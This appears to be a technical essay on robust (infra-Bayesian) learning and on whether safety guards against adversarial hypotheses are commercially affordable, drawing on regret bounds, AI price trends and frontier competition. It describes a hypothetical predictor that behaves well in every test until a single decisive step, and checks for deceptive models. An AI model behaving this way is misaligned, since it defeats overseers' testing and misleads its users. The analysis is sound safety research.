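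Regret grows only with the logarithm of T if the hypotheses are clearly separated. This means that whenever a false hypothesis would lead the learner to a worse action, it predicts outcomes for that action that the true one rules out by a clear margin. Wide and Narrow do not meet this condition, because both allow B to average 0.85.

Learning can also be much slower if hypotheses use inequalities, such as "this quantity is at most a half". Kosoy constructs a family in which each hypothesis allows everything on one side of a boundary, and proves that regret must grow at least like

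T^((D−3)/(D−1))

where D is the number of dimensions in which actions can vary. With 21 dimensions, the exponent is 0.9. This is a serious limitation, since a lower limit on an action's reward is perhaps the most natural kind of partial hypothesis.

### Tasks with several steps

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to *reinforcement learning*, in which each action affects the situations the learner faces later. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. At every step it is in one of S states and picks one of A actions, and the opponent picks the next state and the reward within the true hypothesis's limits. Apart from constants and logarithms, regret is at most

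H√(S³AT)

The limit on regret is the square root of HSA × HS² × T. The factor HSA comes from exploration and is the number of combinations of step, state and action. The factor HS² comes from estimating the hypotheses, because it is enough to consider those that single out one action for each step and state. These hypotheses put a lower limit on that action's reward plus the value of the state it leads to, and leave the other actions unconstrained. Inequalities worsen the limit on regret less here because the numbers of states and actions are finite.

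With ten steps, ten states and four actions, the two quantities are 400 and 1,000. Appel and Kosoy scale rewards so that the guaranteed reward for a whole episode is at most 1. Ignoring constants, the limit is therefore uninformative until T reaches 400 × 1,000 = 400,000 episodes, and it guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after 40 million. An earlier limit grew faster, like T^(2/3), but depended less on the number of states. On the same scale of rewards, the newer limit is lower only after S⁷A episodes, which here is also 40 million.

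For general problems, Appel and Kosoy estimate the world with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds stray outside the limits of a true hypothesis, its bettor makes a profit on average. No bettor can win more than all the wealth, so the total squared distance by which the odds stray is at most

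ln(2N/δ)

where N is the number of hypotheses and δ is the chance that the limit fails. For δ = 0.01, this is 9.9 with a hundred hypotheses and 19.1 with a million. The formula resembles the ln(1/w) of an ordinary mixture, and it means that adding a hypothesis like Narrow makes estimation only slightly harder. It might still make exploration harder, which the regret bound counts separately.

The market also needs a bettor who always bets that rewards will be lower than the odds imply. Suppose the true hypothesis sets a minimum reward of 0.7 for an action, the actual reward is 0.8, and the odds imply 0.9. The odds are consistent with the hypothesis, so its bettor has nothing to correct, yet the learner would keep overestimating the reward. The pessimistic bettor profits from the difference and brings the odds down.

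### The computation needed

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its regret. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for one linear case.

In this case, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, each of any dimension. The reward is linear, and the true hypothesis consists of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome. The learner must learn which combinations of action and average outcome satisfy the equations. These combinations lie in a flat subspace. Without noise, each new kind of observation would reveal another direction in it.

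Because observations are noisy, the simpler of Kosoy and Pathak's two algorithms represents what it has learned by an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions it has seen and short in the others. It works in blocks of n rounds:

1. For each action, it considers the average outcomes that lie inside the ellipsoid and finds the lowest reward among them.
2. It picks the action for which this lowest reward is highest. If some action has no outcomes inside the ellipsoid, it picks that action to learn about it.
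3. It repeats the action for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid starts small and leaves out bad outcomes the learner has not yet seen, so the algorithm is optimistic. Averaging over a block reduces the noise to about 1/√n, which keeps the ellipsoid close to the true subspace. Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n enlargements. In every full block that does not cause an enlargement, the average reward is at most about 1/√n below V*. The learner does not need to learn directions that the opponent never uses.

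Total regret is roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means blocks of 10,000 rounds and regret on the order of 10,000. A second algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes depart far enough from the ellipsoid's predictions, which lowers the regret to the order of √T, or 1,000 in this example. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

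Small generalisations make the problem *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three changes:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list, instead of a ball.
- The actions form a polytope, such as a cube, instead of a ball.
- The coefficients that multiply the outcome in the equations also depend on the action.

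The first change is the most discouraging because a learner that observes one of finitely many outcomes would naturally use a simplex. Kosoy's √T limit on regret covers hypotheses of this kind, so a learner could collect enough data and still be unable to process it in time. Like all NP-hardness results, this one concerns the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier.

In all three cases, even someone who knew the true hypothesis would find it hard to work out the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where working out the best action from the true hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. Each hypothesis is that every pair in a particular group of k people in a network is linked. The learner picks a group of k people each round and earns the share of pairs in it that are linked. Anyone who knows the true hypothesis can pick its group and earn 1. The learner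 may see the whole network in every round, but to earn 1 it has to find k people who are all linked to one another, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

### Adversarial worlds and adversarial hypotheses

The opponent in a robust bandit can deceive the learner by letting B yield 0.9 for a hundred rounds and then cutting its reward to 0.3. If Wide is true, the learner gains 40 units over the guarantee in the first hundred rounds, and could keep picking B for another 200 before its regret became positive. A low-regret learner would normally have switched to A by then. Under the theory, the learner is therefore well protected against an adversarial *world*, provided that total reward is what matters.

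The learner's protection against adversarial hypotheses is weaker. The opponent chooses only among the possibilities that the true hypothesis allows, but the learner chooses which hypothesis to act on, and it picks the most optimistic plausible one. Under the veto, a learner acts on the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis instead. An adversarial hypothesis can therefore mislead an optimistic learner by predicting a better outcome than the others do. The learner tests that prediction by acting on it, which does little harm if the action can lose only a little and the learner can try again. If a single trial could lose 1,000 units instead of 1, the bound on regret would be about a thousand times larger.

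D from the worked example can't occur in a robust bandit of this kind, because each hypothesis has to give the same limits in every round. It can occur in reinforcement learning if the 101 steps make up one episode. The learner would then see D fail at the end of an episode and could rely on it less in the next. But if step 101 happens only once, T is 1, and the regret bound allows the learner to lose everything.

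Partial hypotheses might still reduce the weight of adversarial ones. In a prior that favours short descriptions, leaving out ten bits of detail makes a hypothesis about a thousand times more probable, so an honest hypothesis could gain a lot of weight by not describing everything. An adversarial hypothesis can leave out details too, and none of the regret bounds shows which would gain more. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism is a separate theory of how hypotheses should refer to the physical world. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) covers it along with bridge rules and malign priors.

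A developer could also merge an honest hypothesis and an adversarial one into a single credal set, which lets the opponent choose between them. Suppose that A gives a reward of 0.5 and B gives 0.8 under the honest hypothesis, which is correct, and that B gives nothing under the adversarial one. The merged hypothesis guarantees only 0.5, from A. A learner that considers only this hypothesis can pick A forever and have no regret, even though it gets 0.3 less per round than it would from B. If the developer also keeps the honest hypothesis as a separate one, a low-regret learner has to get nearly 0.8 per round. It can do that only by trying B, which is the risk that merging the hypotheses was meant to avoid.

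## Whether the cost makes a robust learner uncompetitive

Earlier sections mostly compared guarded learners with ideal ones, such as a predictor that knows the true hypothesis. A company deciding whether to use a guard is more likely to look at a rival's system that has none. One pessimistic argument about that comparison runs as follows:

1. A guard makes a system perform worse or cost more.
2. Rivals can leave the guard out.
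3. Developers and customers choose systems by performance and cost.
4. Developers will therefore drop the guard.

AI safety researchers often call the cost in the first premise an *alignment tax*, meaning any performance, money or time that a developer gives up by building the safe version of a system instead of the unsafe one. The argument depends on the size of this tax. Reserving 1 per cent of a forecaster's prior for a trusted component adds at most 0.01 nats of loss over a whole run, which is too little to make a customer change supplier. Running a hundred networks instead of one is a much larger tax, and customers might change supplier over it.

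Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A method has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. A guard that needs ten training runs could undermine training competitiveness, and one that refuses too many requests could undermine performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness allows some overhead, measured as delay relative to the developer's lead. A developer who is a year ahead can accept a delay that would erase a one-month lead.

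A check on finished models can also raise the cost of training. Hubinger considers a check for deceptive behaviour that models might rarely pass, because training doesn't naturally produce networks that are transparent enough to inspect. If one model in ten passed, the developer would have to train ten on average for each one it could release.

### A hundred networks instead of one

The largest estimates of the slowdown come from Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, which criticises guards that require several hypotheses to agree. Demski argues that the number of networks a developer needs depends on the chance that a single training run produces a safe one. If that chance is 10 per cent, the developer needs about ten networks and faces a tenfold slowdown. If it is 0.01 per cent, the slowdown is about 10,000-fold.

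These figures are on the low side. Ten independent runs with a 10 per cent chance each would have only a 65 per cent chance of including a safe network. To be 99 per cent sure of having one, the developer would need 44 runs, or about 46,000 if the chance per run is 0.01 per cent. But a developer with enough processors could train and run all the networks at once, so the guard would multiply the computing bill more than the waiting time.

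Michael Cohen, whose imitation learner prompted the criticism, replied that the comparison was unfair. He argued that a learner that follows only its most probable hypothesis still has to examine many others to find it, and that this search is most of the work. A learner that requires agreement among several hypotheses does the same search but also keeps the next most probable ones.

Cohen is right about an explicitly Bayesian learner. Such a learner needs every hypothesis's prediction at every step to update its weights, so it already has the predictions of the hundred best. But Demski pointed out that deep learning avoids this work. Training holds one setting of the network at a time and improves it step by step without comparing it with alternatives, so there are no next-best hypotheses to keep.

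The developer could save earlier versions of the network from the same training run, but Demski thought these would be poor substitutes for separately trained networks. They would resemble one another too closely for their agreement to mean much, and the older ones would be less accurate, causing needless disagreements. If the final network contained a harmful structure, the earlier versions would probably contain its beginnings. Demski concluded that the developer would need separate runs, which multiply the computation for both training and use by the number of networks.

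Cohen doubted that training huge numbers of networks would help, and he did not propose it. He argued that any generally intelligent system has to generate diverse hypotheses internally, so a single large network may already contain many of them, and the practical problem would be to extract them. Demski asked how anyone would check whether the hypotheses agree. Cohen had no method, though he thought the problem was clear and possibly tractable. If someone solved it, the overhead could be far below a hundredfold. Until then, the reply answers the objection that the learner in Cohen's theorems is slow, but it doesn't answer the same objection to a guard built from ordinary neural networks.

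### Networks that fail together

Separate training runs help only if they fail for different reasons, but Demski thinks uncertainty about whether a training method gives safe results is "probably almost entirely correlated" across runs.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a method never produces a safe network, and that otherwise each run has a 20 per cent chance of producing one. A single run still has a 10 per cent chance of producing a safe network, but ten runs have only a 45 per cent chance of producing at least one, and no number of runs can raise this above 50 per cent. The developer would do better to spend the money on a different training method.

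Independent errors make unanimous agreement less common. If each network gives a wrong answer on a random 1 per cent of decisions, at least one of ten networks will be wrong on 10 per cent of decisions, and at least one of a hundred on 63 per cent. With a hundred networks, a guard that acts only on unanimous answers would have to refuse or ask for help most of the time. If the networks made the same mistakes, the guard would refuse less often but also give less protection. Ideally, the networks would agree on ordinary decisions and differ only in any harmful tendencies, but nobody knows how to produce such a set on purpose.

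A developer could reduce the computation by sharing the early part of training among the networks. If ten networks share the first 90 per cent of a run and are trained separately for the rest, training takes 1.9 times as much computation as a single run, instead of ten times as much. But all ten networks will inherit anything harmful learned in the shared part.

The system can also save computation by running all the networks only when the stakes are high. If this happens on 5 per cent of requests, a system with ten networks uses 1.45 times the computation of a single network. This approach suits the worked example, because D does its damage at a single important step. The approach fails if the system can't tell in advance which step is important.

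The overheads measured for adversarial training come from defending against a different threat, as discussed earlier. Guo and Kong used a more similar setup in their experiment with a hundred image classifiers, but they added the adversarial models themselves.

Neither kind of result directly measures the cost of a guard against adversarial hypotheses. To measure it, researchers could train several large models with different data and methods, plant a delayed failure in some of them, and record the computation used, the harmless requests refused and the failures prevented. Even this experiment would not show whether models trained in ordinary ways share a harmful tendency that nobody planted.

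### Turning an overhead into a delay

A tenfold overhead may amount to a delay of less than a year, because the price of AI has been falling so fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games.

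If the price falls by a factor r each year, a guard that multiplies the cost by k makes a given level of performance as expensive as it was without the guard

12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(r) months

earlier. For r = 13, a twofold overhead is equivalent to about 3 months, a tenfold one to about 11, and a hundredfold one to almost 22.

In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A guard that multiplied the later price by a hundred would have raised it to 4 cents, less than a seventh of the unguarded price in January 2025.

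According to Roodman and Bye, the price of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows evenly in between, the score becomes ten times cheaper in about 7 months and a hundred times cheaper in about 16 months.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that prices for a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses more than 21,000 posted prices to build a price index for AI services, adjusted for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of about 2.1. The table shows the equivalent delay in months for each rate.

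| Overhead | Price falls 13-fold a year | 10-fold | 5-fold | 2.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 times | 11 | 12 | 17 | 38 |
| 100 times | 22 | 24 | 34 | 76 |

The lowest estimate depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. When Zhu excludes those flagged for possible contamination, the ranking of the models hardly changes, but the index moves by 0.49 log points a year. Zhu also finds that the price per completed task, which is what a customer pays, has stopped falling, because reasoning models produce enough extra text per task to outweigh the lower price of text. If that continued, waiting for prices to fall would not make up for even a twofold overhead.

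These findings can all be true. The faster estimates track the cheapest models that reach a fixed score, while customers may prefer newer models that do more and cost more. A guard would then be affordable for older tasks but still expensive for the tasks customers now want done.

The conversion also works only if the guard uses computation. Suppose a machine's decision costs 1 cent and a person's costs $1, and that the system asks a person about 4 per cent of its decisions, as the imitator in the travel-agent simulation did. The guard adds 4 cents per decision, so the guarded system costs five times as much as the unguarded one. If the machine's price falls 13-fold over a year and the person's stays the same, the guarded system will then cost 53 times as much. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly expected the price of completed work to fall much more slowly than the price of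 benchmark scores, because the work also needs checking and a person's approval. Falling prices therefore favour guards that use extra computation over those that rely on people.

### Why this fails at the frontier

The price of reaching a given score can fall only after some system has reached it, so a developer trying to build the most capable system yet has no cheaper earlier version to add a guard to.

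Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running the leading models on benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On one test they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running a reasoning model. A guard that multiplied the cost by 100 would have raised this to about $300,000, while the same guard raises the price of the science test to 4 cents per question.

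Some of the progress at the frontier also comes from this extra spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scores on the same science test would have improved about half as fast if the cost of running the models had stayed fixed. A developer who must pay for a guard out of a fixed budget gives up part of that improvement.

The cost of a guard is also a problem in training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a guard multiplied that bill by ten, the company would need about 20 months of growth at its current rate to afford what it now does without one. If a guard applied to only 1 per cent of the spending but made that part a hundred times more expensive, the total would still roughly double.

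Falling prices help rivals too, so the guarded system stays behind. Epoch AI reports that the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 11-month lag is about 13 points. For comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored about 10 points higher than its o1-mini, which was released seven months earlier, in September 2024. Customers would notice a difference of that size in demanding work, though perhaps not in routine work.

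How much lag a developer can accept depends on how close its rivals are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, roughly estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). At the 13-fold rate, a twofold overhead would use up most or all of a typical lead over another US company. A tenfold overhead would use up nearly all of a 12-month lead over Chinese developers, and a hundredfold overhead would exceed that lead by about ten months. A twofold overhead is therefore about the most that a leading US company could accept alone under Hubinger's definition, and a company without a lead could accept none.

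A developer that lags also has to compete with free models. In *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, and infers that a fixed level of capability would not give a company a market advantage for long. A guard with a tenfold overhead could leave a company selling a model about as capable as one people can run at home. People who run an open model can also choose whether to run its guard.

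### What an unguarded system can lose

The third premise counts only the guard's cost. A customer who cares about cost should also count the losses when an adversarial hypothesis misleads the system. Earlier sections compared these losses with the guard's cost by checking whether p × L is greater than c.

Suppose a task costs $1 without a guard and $10 with one, so that c is $9. If a misled system would cause a loss of $9 million, the guard is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above one in a million per task. If the loss would be $100, the chance has to be above 9 per cent. A hospital or a bank might therefore pay for a guard that would not be worthwhile on a system that suggests films. For a hospital or a bank, the main alternative may also be a human expert rather than a cheaper AI system. If the expert charges $100 for the task, the guarded system is still far cheaper.

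Customers can see the price of the guard but not its protection. In the worked example, a customer who tried a forecaster that follows D and one that follows H for a hundred steps would find no difference in their forecasts. If the forecaster that follows H cost more because of its guard, the trial would give the customer no reason to pay the difference. The loss from following D appears only at step 101, by which time the customer may already have chosen the cheaper system. Even a customer who would gladly pay for protection may have no way to tell which system provides it, and this is perhaps the best reason to accept the third premise.

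The developer making this decision may also not bear the full loss. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the $9 million, it has reason to add the guard only when the chance of that loss is above one in 100,000.

Legal liability could narrow that gap. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI regulation. But what counts as reasonable may depend on what other developers do. If none of them uses a guard because they all think it too expensive, a court might not consider it careless to omit it. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that liability is not enough without regulation. Liability also works poorly for disasters so large that the company could not pay for them.

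### Rules that bind rivals

The second premise is false if every serious rival has a similar handicap. For example, a rule that delays all of them by three months doesn't change their order.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the frontier. Under such a law, a guard against adversarial hypotheses would matter mainly if it helped a developer pass an assessment. The assessors would therefore need to recognise that the guard works, and they face the same difficulty as the customer, because D behaves well in every test before step 101.

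The proposed limit on self-improvement shows how large a shared delay might be. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effect of applying the rule to every improvement from January 2027. It would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. At the 13-fold rate, these delays correspond to overheads of about 1.5 times and 2 to 3 times. The comparison is crude, because Lifland's model concerns a period in which progress may be much faster than in the past. Still, the head of a leading company has proposed a law that would delay progress about as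 much as a guard with a moderate overhead.

National rules would not bind developers abroad. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the US lead, so international coordination is probably necessary. Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much safety is enough. A domestic rule could make a guard with a twofold overhead practical, but a guard with a hundredfold overhead would probably need an agreement that included China.

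### Delays that a developer has accepted

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he says the delay was mainly for work on the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident caused it. He also calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

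The six-week delay is evidence against the strongest form of the pessimistic argument, that no developer will accept a disadvantage its rivals can avoid. At the 13-fold rate, six weeks is equivalent to an overhead of about 34 per cent. An overhead of that size would cover consulting ten networks on nearly 4 per cent of requests, but not training the ten networks separately.

Six weeks may overstate what the company gave up, because its other research continued. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A delay of two or three days would be equivalent to an overhead of about 2 per cent. He expects a longer delay from another of Anthropic's commitments, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research. If the company kept to this throughout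 a period of rapid automation, the two milestones would come about two and four weeks later, respectively.

Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of training and would use the time for later stages of development it had already planned. Another considered the delay part of a wider effort, because Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. This commenter added that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount in the autumn because of safety problems. A one-off delay is also easier to accept than a guard that adds to the cost of every request.

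The evidence of racing is at least as strong. Spending on computation is growing three- or fourfold a year, and Amodei, who has argued for slowing down, still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He calls the commercial "race to the bottom" very real but believes a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

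This mechanism could help a guard whose benefits customers can't see, because researchers who understand the guard might prefer to work for a company that uses it. The mechanism would work less well if the guard made the company fall behind, since Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence on the others. Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to stay ahead also pushes its rivals to go faster, and that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not.
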